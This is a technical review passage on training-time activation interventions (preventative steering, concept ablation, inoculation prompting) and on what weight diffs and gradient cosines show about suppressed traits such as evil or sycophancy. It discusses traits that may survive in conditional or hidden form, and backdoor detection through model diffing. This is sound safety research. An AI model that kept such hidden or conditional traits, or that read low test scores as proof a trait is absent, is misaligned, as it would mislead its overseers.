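# Weight-space evidence for what a training-time activation intervention prevented

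## Training-time activation interventions and the evidence they leave in the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model a little further, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. The model tends to learn whatever the examples have in common, including things nobody wanted. Fine-tuning on sales conversations, for instance, may teach a model the product range but also to flatter. Training-time activation interventions are methods for teaching the product range without the flattery. During fine-tuning, they alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The developer then removes the alteration and deploys the model with the weights (the stored parameters that training adjusts) that the altered training produced.

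After training with these methods, the model often shows little or none of the trait, but it is less clear why. The weights may never have taken on the trait, they may have taken on something that opposes it, or the trait may still be there and show only under prompts that nobody tried. The difference matters if the model will be trained further or used in a new setting, and testing the model's answers may not reveal it. Better evidence might come from the gradients during training and the weights afterwards.

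### Activations, directions and adapters

A language model of the usual transformer type splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, which passes up through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe it as a shared channel. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

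$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention module (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The equations omit a normalisation step. Since each layer only adds to the stream, $h_\ell$ equals the initial token vectors plus everything added by the layers up to $\ell$. A vector inserted after layer 20 therefore reaches every later layer but doesn't change what the earlier layers compute.

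Many concepts seem to have their own direction in this space. The projection of $h$ onto the direction tracks how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to $h$ makes the model express the concept. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts behave this way, and substantial evidence against a version in which all concepts do.

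The target direction is the one that a researcher takes to stand for the unwanted trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and computed the direction as a difference of means. The model answered trait-eliciting questions under a system prompt that told it to be evil, and answered them again under a neutral one. A second model, acting as judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for evil, and the researchers kept a pair only if the first answer scored at least 50 and the second less than 50. They then averaged the activations at each layer over the tokens of the answers and subtracted:

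$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{anti-trait}}$$

The result is one vector per layer, which the literature calls a persona vector. The model may also represent the trait in other ways, so any measurement along $v$ may miss part of that representation. Barez and colleagues argue the same for refusal, where a direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing without capturing everything in the model that bears on refusal.

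Most of the relevant experiments fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen. For a weight matrix $W$ it learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and uses

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. If $A$ has $r$ rows, the product $BA$ has rank at most $r$, so it can read from at most $r$ independent input directions and write to at most $r$ output directions. Grant and colleagues used rank 64 on all the linear matrices in the attention modules and MLPs, and trained for three passes over 4,681 examples. For someone looking for evidence in the weights this is convenient. The weight diff, meaning fine-tuned weights minus starting weights, is exactly $s\,BA$, and everything the run learned is in it.

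### How the interventions work

Preventative steering adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. At a chosen layer, and at every token, the training code replaces $h_\ell$ with

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \varepsilon v$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. After training it drops the added term. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Grant and colleagues call it positive preventative steering (PPS). Adding evil to prevent evil sounds backwards. The usual rationale goes as follows. The fine-tuning data contain evil answers, to which the starting model gives a low probability. Ordinary training would raise that probability by changing the weights. With $\varepsilon v$ in place the model already leans towards such answers, so the weights have less left to supply. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, who re-implemented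 the method as a baseline for their own, describe the vector as a constant "dose" that relieves the pressure to move the weights along that direction.

Studies differ in where they steer and in the coefficient they use. Grant and colleagues steer at the output of the 20th of 28 layers with $\varepsilon = 2$, while Riché and colleagues steer at one layer with a coefficient of 5. The group that introduced the method adds vectors at all layers in its post *follow up experiments on preventative steering*. The coefficients are not directly comparable because the vectors differ in length and in where they are added.

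Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the concept away where preventative steering supplies it. It needs a subspace, a small set of directions, that stands for the unwanted concept. The original method compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the task data, finds the main directions of change, and has a person or another model pick out those that express the concept. Riché and colleagues changed the source of the comparison. They first trained a separate LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, compared activations with and without it on the same text, and kept the top five principal components at each of three layers as candidates. A judge model then read the passages that activated each candidate most and scored its relevance to the trait, and only candidates with a score of at least 70 out of 100 went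 into the subspace. If the columns of $Q_\ell$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, training uses

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - Q_\ell Q_\ell^\top h_\ell$$

Projecting out a concept's directions removes the concept from what later layers receive. Because training differentiates through this step, the projection also removes those directions from the gradient passed back to earlier layers. Those layers therefore get no signal to write more or less of the concept at that point. Preventative steering instead adds a constant, which leaves the backward pass through that layer unchanged. With steering, the gradient changes only because later layers receive a different input.

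The main comparison method edits the training text instead of the activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. By default, the model learned both habits. When they began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." and left it out at test time, the model answered in English, but often still in capitals. They argue that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on training to change the model globally.

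Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat steering and inoculation prompting as the same operation applied in different places, and call it "explaining away". They write the ideal result of training with a reward as the starting model's probabilities multiplied by one factor for each rewarded concept. If a vector or a prompt already supplies the factor for an unwanted concept, training does not have to build it into the weights. They place CAFT in the same family, though it fits less well because it deletes the concept's representation and so supplies no factor. Grant and colleagues compared steering and prompting directly and concluded that the two are not interchangeable in practice.

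### What researchers can measure, and when

Weight gradients and activation gradients are easy to confuse. Training computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next tokens, and then the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight. The optimiser uses this weight gradient to change the weights. The same calculation also gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each activation, $\partial \mathcal L/\partial h_{\ell,t}$, for layer $\ell$ and token $t$. This activation gradient has the same dimension as $h_{\ell,t}$, so a researcher can compare it with a target direction. But the optimiser changes activations only by changing weights, and each weight update combines gradients from many tokens, so the change in $h_{\ell,t}$ need not follow its own gradient.

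Grant and colleagues project the activation gradient onto the target direction by taking a cosine. If $g$ stands for the activation gradient at one token with its sign reversed, the measure is

$$C = \frac{g \cdot v}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Reversing the sign makes $g$ the direction in which training would move the activation if it could do so directly. A positive cosine is an amplifying signal, towards the trait, and a negative one is an attenuating signal. For the main measurement, taken before training starts, the researchers run the starting model on 200 of the training examples, with and without the vector or prompt, and compare the cosines at layer 20. Preventative steering turns the signal from amplifying to attenuating, and inoculation prompts bring it close to zero. The researchers also repeat the measurement at checkpoints saved during training. Each measurement takes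 little compute because it needs no completed run, but it captures the push on the model at one moment, not the cumulative effect over hundreds of steps.

Computing a weight diff requires a finished run, or at least a saved checkpoint. Studying what an intervention prevented requires two runs, one with the intervention and an undefended run, which is the same fine-tuning on the same data without it. A researcher can then measure how large each diff is, how much of it writes along the target direction, and what one contains that the other lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) made this type of measurement on a related problem. They built steering permanently into the weights of five models, fine-tuned the models further, and checked how far the later update reversed the original edit.

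Model diffing is the broader study of how two related models differ, and *Diff Mining* (2026) defines it as the study of changes in representations and internal circuitry over the course of fine-tuning. It starts with two finished models and usually without a hypothesis about what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sort the methods by what they compare:

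- Weight-based methods take the weight diff of each layer and extract its top singular vectors, which are the directions that the fine-tuned model writes into the residual stream most strongly compared with its predecessor.
- Activation-based methods run both models on ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning, average the difference in their activations, and translate it into a ranked list of words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) scores such lists by how many of the top 20 tokens are relevant to the fine-tuning data.
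- Output-based methods compare only the probabilities that the models give to the next token. *Diff Mining* looks for shifts there that are too small to show in the text a model produces.

Another tool, the crosscoder, learns one shared dictionary of interpretable directions for both models, so researchers can look for entries that matter in only one of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning is narrow and the changes are local. This is the usual situation in this field, and the paper proposes a variant intended to fix the problem.

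The choice of models to compare matters as much as the tool. Most diffing work compares a fine-tuned model with its starting point. Petrowitsch and colleagues were looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, and they also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger as high in a control without a backdoor as in the backdoored model. The method had found what the model learned to read, which alone was not evidence of a hidden behaviour. The corresponding control for a trait that an intervention kept out is the undefended run.

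### One low score, five explanations

In one experiment, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned on moderately evil answers. The undefended model scored 34.3 out of 100 for evil, averaged over 200 responses to 20 questions. With preventative steering the score was 1.3, and with inoculation prompting it was 2.0. The two defended models scored almost the same on this test, although different training signals produced them. The score alone is not enough to determine what either intervention prevented.

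To show that an intervention prevented something, one needs to know what the same run would have learned without it. The same run means the same starting weights, data and settings, with only the vector or the projection removed. The undefended run is the natural stand-in for this counterfactual, but it is imperfect because the two runs have different weights after the first update, and each later gradient depends on the current weights.

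At least five explanations fit a low trait score, and each makes a different prediction about the weights.

1. Training blocked the trait, in the sense that it never made the update that would have produced it. The defended weight diff should then resemble the undefended one with a specific piece missing.
2. Training counteracted the trait by making an update that works against it, whether or not it also learned the trait. The defended diff should contain a component that pushes activations against the target direction and that the undefended diff lacks.
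3. The model learned some of the trait by another route, and the score is low because this version is weaker or takes a form that the test misses. The defended diff should overlap little with the target direction and still contain a piece that makes the trait more likely when a researcher adds it to the starting model.
4. The trait became conditional, absent in ordinary tests and present in particular contexts. The defended diff should contain an update that produces the trait, along with changes that let it act only on certain inputs.
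5. The intervention slowed learning in general. The defended diff should look like that of an undefended run stopped early, with the wanted behaviour underdeveloped too.

General slowing of learning is the easiest of the five to overlook. Riché and colleagues point out that a learning rate of zero also prevents every unwanted trait. They therefore use only training data that show a wanted trait alongside the unwanted one, so that a method that merely stops learning fails the test. Grant and colleagues ran a similar check by training on evil answers written entirely in capitals. An undefended model then wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for one trained with preventative steering at their standard strength, so steering also blocked much of a harmless habit.

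Several of the explanations can be true of the same run. On more intensely evil data, preventative steering at that same strength lowered the average score from about 92 to 33, but 30% of the responses still scored 50 or more. The reason the model didn't acquire most of the trait may differ from the reason it acquired the rest.

The evidence has three main interpretations. The first is that the activation gradient identifies what the intervention blocked, and that the trait fails to form because the intervention cancels or reverses the data's push along the target direction. The main support is that Grant and colleagues changed how much of the trait the model acquired by forcing the sign of the gradient along that direction. The second is that the intervention changes training more broadly, and the missing trait is one of many consequences. The lost capitals suggest this, as does a result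 in *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, where a model steered against hallucination learned somewhat fewer of the new facts in its training data. The third is that the trait, or the capacity for it, often survives by another route or under a condition. Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning can bring back a behaviour while barely changing the weight edit that had suppressed it, and Riché and colleagues found that a model trained with inoculation prompting can still show the trait when a prompt merely resembles the one used in training.

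These are interpretations of a small literature, most of it from 2025 and 2026 and much of it on models of modest size. Some authors hold parts of more than one. Grant and colleagues supply the best evidence for the gradient view, but they describe the gradient shift as one causally relevant effect of preventative steering and "not a complete account" of it.

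## The view that gradients identify what was blocked

If training on evil answers makes a model evil by moving its activations along an "evil" direction, the activation gradient should show a push along that direction before any weights change. An intervention that keeps the trait out should cancel or reverse this push, while one that fails should leave it in place. This view is appealing because it identifies a specific change that the intervention prevented. On this view, the training signal stopped pointing along the evil direction, so the weight updates did not move the model that way.

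The view assumes that data can push a model along one identifiable axis. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives independent evidence of this. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even when that output is only number sequences. The teacher wrote the training data under a system prompt that induced the trait. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the shift in the student's activations aligned more and more closely with the teacher's vector for the trait. When the teacher wrote under a neutral prompt instead, the similarity between the shift and the vector stayed near 0.1.

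### The signal before training

Grant and colleagues ran their main experiment on intensely evil answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written under evil prompts. Undefended LoRA training on these answers raised the model's evil score from 0 to about 92. Before training, the signal's cosine with the evil vector at layer 20 averaged 0.0122 over 200 of the examples, so the signal was amplifying. Adding the evil vector at that layer, at strength 2, changed the average to −0.0214. Inoculation prompts asking for evil lowered it to 0.0023, while prompts asking for a neutral tone raised it slightly, to 0.0145.

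These cosines are very small. The model's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine within about 0.017 of zero, so a value of 0.0122 at a single token could easily arise by chance. The evidence is the average over all the tokens of 200 sequences, compared with the same average along a random direction, which was close to zero.

The random direction also served as the most important control. When Grant and colleagues added a random vector of the same length as the evil one, the signal along that random axis turned attenuating as well, and the shift was even larger than the one the evil vector caused along its own axis. A short calculation explains this. Steering adds $\varepsilon v$ at every token, so the loss changes with the strength $\varepsilon$ at the rate

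$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \tilde h_{\ell,t}} \cdot v$$

The right-hand side is the activation gradient along $v$, summed over tokens. The signal is therefore amplifying while adding slightly more of the vector would improve the model's predictions, and attenuating once adding more would worsen them. (The averaged cosine follows this sum closely but not exactly, because it gives every token equal weight.) A large random vector only disrupts the model, so training counteracts it. A small amount of the evil vector helps the model predict evil answers. For that vector, the cosine crosses zero at a strength of about 0.56, and the experiment used more than three times that strength.

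Any vector of that length would produce nearly the same attenuating signal at strength 2, so that signal can't be the evidence of specificity. The evil vector differs from the random one because, before either was added, the data were already pushing the model along the evil axis but not along the random one. Adding the random vector barely changed the signal along the evil axis, so the original push remained. Behaviour in a later test agrees with this. Grant and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on answers in pirate speech. The undefended run scored 95.2 out of 100 for the trait, a run with a random vector 89.2, and a run with the pirate vector 2.5.

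The choice of direction matters for CAFT too. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) found that removing directions people had judged misaligned reduced misalignment more than removing random ones, and that training on fewer examples did not give the same result. A commenter on the post said that adding a vector and removing one seem like opposites but have similar outcomes. The gradient view offers an explanation, since both operations remove an amplifying signal along the unwanted direction.

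Comparing gradients can also distinguish interventions that have similar results. Grant and colleagues asked whether an inoculation prompt is equivalent to a steering vector. They measured the average shift that the evil prompts cause in each layer's activations, then added those shifts as vectors at all 28 layers in place of the prompts. This imitation defended well, with a final evil score of 13.0 compared with 31.6 for the real prompts. But its gradients had an average cosine of only 0.428 with the gradients under the real prompts, lower than the 0.665 for a model with no defence. The imitation was imperfect, because a shift added at one layer carries into the next and can compound. Still, the gradient comparison rules out a simple equivalence between the prompts and these added vectors, which test scores alone would not have ruled out.

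### From the signal to the activations

Training reaches the activations only through the weights. Write $J_t$ for the matrix of derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to the weights up to that layer, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent then changes the activation at token $t$ by approximately

$$\Delta h_t \approx -\eta\, J_t \sum_{t'} J_{t'}^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_{t'}}$$

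The gradient at token $t$ is one term in the sum, and the matrices can change its direction. Grant and colleagues therefore took one such step on each of 100 evil sequences, with and without the vector, and measured the resulting change in activations with the vector removed. Compared with the step taken without it, the vector turned the update away from the evil direction in 88% of the sequences at layer 16 and in all of them at layers 20 and 24. Inoculation prompts had the same effect in 67%, 93% and 93% of the sequences at the same layers. Unlike this check, real training uses LoRA and a more elaborate optimiser, but the check does connect the gradient to a change in activations caused by the weight update.

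After a full training run of hundreds of steps, the researchers removed every vector and prompt, ran the models on evil text and projected their layer-20 activations onto the evil direction. Compared with the starting model, the undefended model had moved 5.7 units towards evil, and the model trained with inoculation prompts had moved 2.2 units towards it. The steered model had moved 7.0 units away from evil.

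Training with the vector produced an update that works against the evil direction. If the vector had only blocked an update, the projection should have stayed close to its starting value, as it nearly did with the prompts. In the terms used earlier, the intervention counteracted the trait along this axis, so "blocked" describes only part of what happened.

The difference is easier to see in models that are already evil. Grant and colleagues took a model that had reached an evil score of 34.3 after training on moderately evil data, and trained it on the same data again. Without any defence, the signal along the evil axis was now −0.0039, because the model had little left to learn from the data in that direction, and the score ended at 30.3. With the vector, the signal was −0.0414 and the score fell to 2.1. Inoculation prompts drawn from a set of three gave a signal of −0.0108 and a score practically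 the same as without a defence, at 29.9. Single fixed prompts lowered the score somewhat more, to 25.5 on average.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on a heavily evil model, which started at 91.7, and varied the steering strength. At each strength they tested from both starting points, steering removed as much of the trait from this model as it kept out of a clean one, to within 2.8 points. The final score depended on the steering strength and hardly at all on whether the model was already evil, which is difficult to explain if the intervention only stops learning.

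However, the activation measurements don't fully match the evil scores. On intensely evil data, the steered model at strength 2 still scored about 33 for evil, whereas the starting model scored 0, yet the steered model's activations lie further from the evil end of the axis. The average position along this axis therefore doesn't capture whatever produces the remaining evil answers. This may be partly because the projection averages over given text, while the score comes from answers the model writes itself. The model may also have acquired some of the trait in a way that the vector misses.

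### How the signal changes during training

The researchers measured the cosine again at checkpoints of each run, on the first 100 training sequences. They probed every checkpoint with and without the defence, a comparison that can separate what the weights had learned from what the vector was supplying.

| Run | How they probed it | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | nothing added | 0.0122 | −0.0041 |
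| Preventative steering | with the vector | −0.0226 | −0.0040 |
| Preventative steering | without the vector | 0.0122 | 0.0308 |
| Inoculation prompting | with the prompts | 0.0016 | −0.0047 |

In the undefended run, the amplifying signal disappears because the model has learned the trait. The attenuating signal in the steered run also fades, but because the weights gradually adjust to the constant vector until the data and vector together leave little to correct. Consistent with this, the activations' projection onto the evil direction fell from −22.8 to −30.2 and then varied by only 0.6 over the second half of the run.

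In the third row, the vector has been removed from the finished steered model, and training on the same data pushes the model towards evil with a cosine two and a half times that of the untrained model. This is good evidence that the weights have not learned the trait along this axis, because a model that had learned it would show no remaining push, like the undefended one. The steered weights fit the evil data only with the vector in place, so if a developer continued training on the same data without it, the first update would point more directly towards the trait than it did originally. The cosine measures the direction of the update and not its size, so it can't be used to predict how quickly the model would then become evil.

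Grant and colleagues found the same pattern on this model for five of the six traits they studied besides evil (the exception was Spanish), and for evil on two other models. In the run that steered against writing in capitals, for example, the cosine without the vector reached 0.0998 by the end.

### How much of the change lies along the trait axis

The measurements so far cover only a direction that the researchers chose in advance. To examine the whole change, Grant and colleagues subtracted the undefended gradient from the defended one for each of 200 sequences and used principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the difference. They did not subtract the mean first, so that a shift common to all the sequences would count. Under steering, the leading direction accounted for 65.2% of the squared size of the change, and the next for 3.8%. Under inoculation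 prompting, the leading direction accounted for 38.9%.

Steering therefore makes a more concentrated change to the gradient, which is consistent with the idea that it blocks something specific. The leading direction is also related to evil. Its cosine with the evil vector was 0.254, compared with 0.082 for a sycophancy vector and 0.012 for a random one. For inoculation prompting, the leading direction's cosine with the evil vector was 0.154.

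But a cosine of 0.254 is a modest overlap. Its square is about 0.065, so only 6.5% of this leading direction's squared length lies along the evil axis. Even if the smaller components contributed as much as they could, less than 8% of the total change would lie along that axis. In the first version of their paper, Grant and colleagues concluded that steering primarily changes the gradient along the vector's own axis. They withdrew this conclusion in the later version, where they call the sign flip a specific and causally relevant component of the change, but not the dominant one. At strength 9, where the defence against evil is nearly complete, the change was even more concentrated, at 75.8%, but its leading direction was no more aligned with evil than that of a single inoculation prompt.

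This weakens the strongest form of the gradient view. The flip shows that the intervention reversed the data's push along the evil axis, and the researchers' experiments with forcing the sign of that push make the reversal hard to dismiss as a side effect. But the flip describes less than a tenth of the gradient change, and some of the rest may also matter to the trait.

### Predicting which vector will defend

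A measurement taken before training is more convincing if it predicts something that isn't obvious. To look for such a prediction, Grant and colleagues used vectors for one trait to defend against another. In the first version of their paper, they steered with an evil vector and a sycophancy vector on both evil and sycophantic data, and recorded the signal along the trait that each dataset teaches.

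At strength 5, the evil vector produced a clearly attenuating signal along both trait axes, with cosines below −0.035. The sycophancy vector produced an attenuating signal only along its own axis, where the cosine reached almost −0.04. The signal along the evil axis remained amplifying. If the sign of the signal decides the outcome, the evil vector should defend against sycophancy, but the sycophancy vector should not defend against evil.

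That is what happened. On evil data, the undefended model scored 90.8. The evil vector reduced this to 42.6, but the sycophancy vector reduced it only to 81.2, even at high strength. On sycophantic data, the score was 50.0 with the sycophancy vector and 57.8 with the evil vector at strength 5, compared with about 94 for undefended training in the later version of the paper.

The asymmetry is valuable because a much simpler rule would have done as well as the gradient if every persona vector defended against every bad trait, or if each defended only against its own. But two of the four combinations pair a vector with its own trait, so only the other two are real tests, and the evil vector needed a large dose to pass one of them.

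### Other traits and models, and the exceptions

Grant and colleagues repeated the measurements for six more traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the average cosine along each trait's own vector before training, followed by the trait scores.

| Trait | Steering strength | Cosine, no vector | Cosine, with vector | Score at start | Score, undefended | Score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
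| Evil | 2 | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Hallucination | 9 | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Pirate speech | 2 | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Capital letters | 2 | 0.0055 | −0.0238 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Optimism | 2 | 0.0062 | −0.0331 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 |

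The results for evil, pirate speech, capital letters and optimism fit the gradient view. The data push the model towards the trait, the vector reverses the push, and the model learns less of the trait or none. Optimism fell below the starting model's level, as it should if the signal actively attenuates the trait. The other three traits pose different problems for the view.

For sycophancy, there is no measured amplifying signal for steering to reverse. The cosine is already slightly negative before steering, but undefended training still makes the model thoroughly sycophantic. Evidently, either the vector misses much of how these data teach sycophancy or averaging over tokens hides it. Steering with that vector works anyway, so it can't work only by reversing a measured push.

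For hallucination, the cosine changes sign as expected, at a steering strength of about 1.14, but steering is a poor defence. At strength 9, steering shifted the cosine almost 16 times as far as inoculation prompts did, but the steered model still scored 86.0 for hallucination, compared with 60.7 for the prompted model.

Spanish is the reverse case, with no flip and a perfect defence. Grant and colleagues attribute this to an unlucky choice of strength. The Spanish vector disrupts the model so badly that the cosine no longer falls smoothly as strength increases. It is −0.0923 at strength 1.5, close to zero at 2, and −0.0534 at 3. Their explanation is reasonable, and they checked it on a finer grid of strengths, but it means that a single measurement at the strength used for training can mislead.

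The results for evil were more consistent on other models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same evil data, bringing the total to four models. In all three, the signal was amplifying at first, at 0.0186, 0.0112 and 0.0034 respectively. Each model's evil vector made the signal attenuating, while a random vector of equal length did not. Steering also lowered the evil scores from above 90 to 42.2, 62.5 and 55.8.

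The Qwen3-4B results support the emphasis on finding the right direction. When the researchers told the model to play an evil character, the judge found none of its 1,000 answers evil, and nearly all were explicit refusals. The usual method therefore produced a vector that separated refusals from normal answers, and steering with it did not defend the model. Steering did work when the researchers instead computed the vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on evil text written by Qwen2.5-14B.

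The main objection to the gradient view is that the size of the shift doesn't rank the defences. If the signal measures what is being blocked, one would expect a larger shift to block more. But Llama-3.1-8B had by far the largest shift of the three new models and only the second-best result. When Grant and colleagues trained on sycophantic data, nine single inoculation prompts gave cosines between −0.0042 and −0.0112 and an average final score of 5.6. Steering at strength 2 gave a much more negative cosine, −0.0233, but a much worse score, 37.2. Raising the strength to 9 made the cosine less negative, at −0.0176, but improved the score to 3.2.

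The random-vector control gives a partial answer. Past the point where the signal changes sign, its slope reflects how badly the vector disrupts the model's predictions, and a random vector can be very disruptive. The size of the shift therefore mixes pressure against the trait with pressure against the disturbance. A cosine also discards the gradient's length and describes only the first step of a run. These are good reasons to trust the sign more than the size, so the measurement can suggest whether a vector will help but can't be used to estimate how much of the trait it will keep out.

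Even as a yes-or-no test, it has had some success in new cases. On Qwen3-4B, the signal for pirate speech changed from amplifying to attenuating as the dose rose, and steering worked. The signal for hallucination was attenuating from the outset at all five layers checked, so there was nothing to reverse. Steering at strength 3 failed there, scoring 98.5 against 99.2 for the undefended run, though inoculation prompts lowered the score to 56.3. These two tests used a slightly different method, averaging the gradients before computing the cosine. The hallucination failure fits the theory, but by the same logic steering should also have failed for sycophancy on the larger Qwen model, where the signal was also attenuating from the outset.

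The basic result for evil doesn't depend on small choices of method. When the researchers computed the loss only on the answers, the cosine still fell from 0.0117 to −0.0173 with the vector and to 0.0018 with the prompts. A second judge model also re-scored 192,000 answers from across the project and did not significantly reverse any of the 5,005 significant differences between runs.

Grant and colleagues recommend the cosine as a check before training, since it takes only one forward and backward pass over a few hundred sequences, but they call it "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for defense". They make a causal claim only for steering, where they hold that the gradient along the trait vector mediates part of the protection. They have no such account for inoculation prompting, because completely removing the signal along that axis does not prevent the trait.

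## The view that the intervention changes training more broadly

Less than 8% of the change that steering makes to the gradient lies along the evil axis, and a model steered against evil also learned less of a harmless habit in the same data. Both facts fit the view that the intervention alters training as a whole. It might make the model learn less of everything, including the trait. It might also give training something new to correct, so that the weights pick up a change that the data alone would not have produced. At least for preventative steering, the evidence for such an added change is better than the evidence that the model learns less of everything.

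### Harmless habits that the model fails to learn

In the capitals experiment, where every evil training answer was in capital letters, the steered model wrote 50.8% of its letters as capitals and the inoculated model 54.8%, against 99.4% without a defence. Grant and colleagues deliberately matched the two defences. For each training example, they drew an inoculation prompt at random from a set, and smaller sets gave a stronger defence. They chose the smallest set with which the model still wrote at least half as many capitals as the undefended model, then the steering strength that gave the closest result. The table shows both habits, evil answers and capitals, at a range of settings, measured on a second set of questions.

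| Intervention | Evil score | Capitals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9 |
| Steering, strength 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7 |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5 |
| Steering, strength 6 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation, ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1 |
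| Inoculation, one prompt | 1.8 | 2.4 |

At strength 1, steering removes about a third of the evil and almost none of the capitals. At strength 2.5 it removes just over three quarters of each, and at strength 3 it removes more of the capitals than of the evil. A single inoculation prompt leaves 2.4% capitals, about the rate in ordinary prose. On this model, any setting that nearly eliminates the evil trait also nearly eliminates the harmless habit of writing in capitals.

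The effect of steering against hallucination is harder to describe as the removal of one mechanism. At strength 9, the model still scored 96.0 for hallucination, compared with 99.8 for the undefended model, but its share of capitals, which is unrelated to hallucination, fell from 99% to 65%.

How much collateral suppression inoculation prompting causes depends heavily on the training recipe. One prompt that asked only for capitals cut the evil score to 18% of its undefended level. The same prompt left the score at 79% when Grant and colleagues switched to the recipe of Tan and colleagues, which computes the loss only on the answers, makes one pass over the data, and uses a smaller adapter and a higher learning rate.

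Collateral suppression also affects things a developer would want to keep. *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* describes teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. The researchers reasoned that new true facts and invented ones look much alike to the model, since it would not previously have stated either, so learning the facts might also make it more likely to invent things. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but hallucination also rose. Steering during training with a coefficient of 1.25 returned hallucination to its starting level, with accuracy on the facts at 79%. Steering therefore removed 14 of the 87 percentage points that ordinary fine-tuning had gained.

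Such vectors are usually used to steer a model as it answers. Steering the ordinarily trained model away from hallucination this way lowered performance far more than preventative steering did. At the strength that brought hallucination back to its starting level, accuracy on the facts fell to 37%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell, whereas preventative steering left them intact. The facts lost under preventative steering are evidence of a side effect, but they don't show that learning slowed in general. Stating an unfamiliar fact and making one up may draw on some of the same changes to the model, in which case even a perfectly targeted intervention would reduce accuracy on the facts.

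### Slower learning or a different end point

If an intervention only slowed learning, the trait should keep growing for as long as training continued. Inoculation with three alternating prompts behaves roughly like this. In the capitals experiment, after one pass over the data, the inoculated model had 9% of the undefended model's evil score and 9% of its capitals. After three passes, it had 35% of the evil score and 51% of the capitals. A developer who stopped after the first pass would have seen the intervention block nearly all of both.

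With steering, by contrast, the evil score rises early and then stays level. It ended at 23.6 in a separate one-pass run and at 33.3 after three passes. The activations also settle partway through training. Together, these results suggest that the vector changes where training ends up more than how fast it gets there.

Disrupting the model is not enough either. When Grant and colleagues added a random vector of the same length as the evil vector, the trained model kept 98% of the undefended evil score. A sycophancy vector rescaled to that length left 95%. Riché and colleagues ran a similar control on their own method, the inoculation adapter. They train this LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, attach it in frozen form while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard it. When they replaced it with a random adapter of equal size, the results were about the same as with no defence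 in all nine of their experiments. An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait somewhat reduced learning of both the wanted and unwanted traits. So a disturbance must contain some learned content to interfere with learning, though that content need not match the trait.

### Steering when there is nothing to block

The best evidence that steering has its own effect on training comes from data without the trait. In the same follow-up experiments, the researchers steered against evil, sycophancy and hallucination while fine-tuning on two harmless datasets, one of correct medical answers and one of answers the model wrote itself, so that training on the latter would not shift its behaviour. Without steering, neither dataset increased any of the three traits. With steering, sycophancy and hallucination fell from modest starting levels to about zero. Evil started near zero and stayed there, and MMLU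 scores barely changed.

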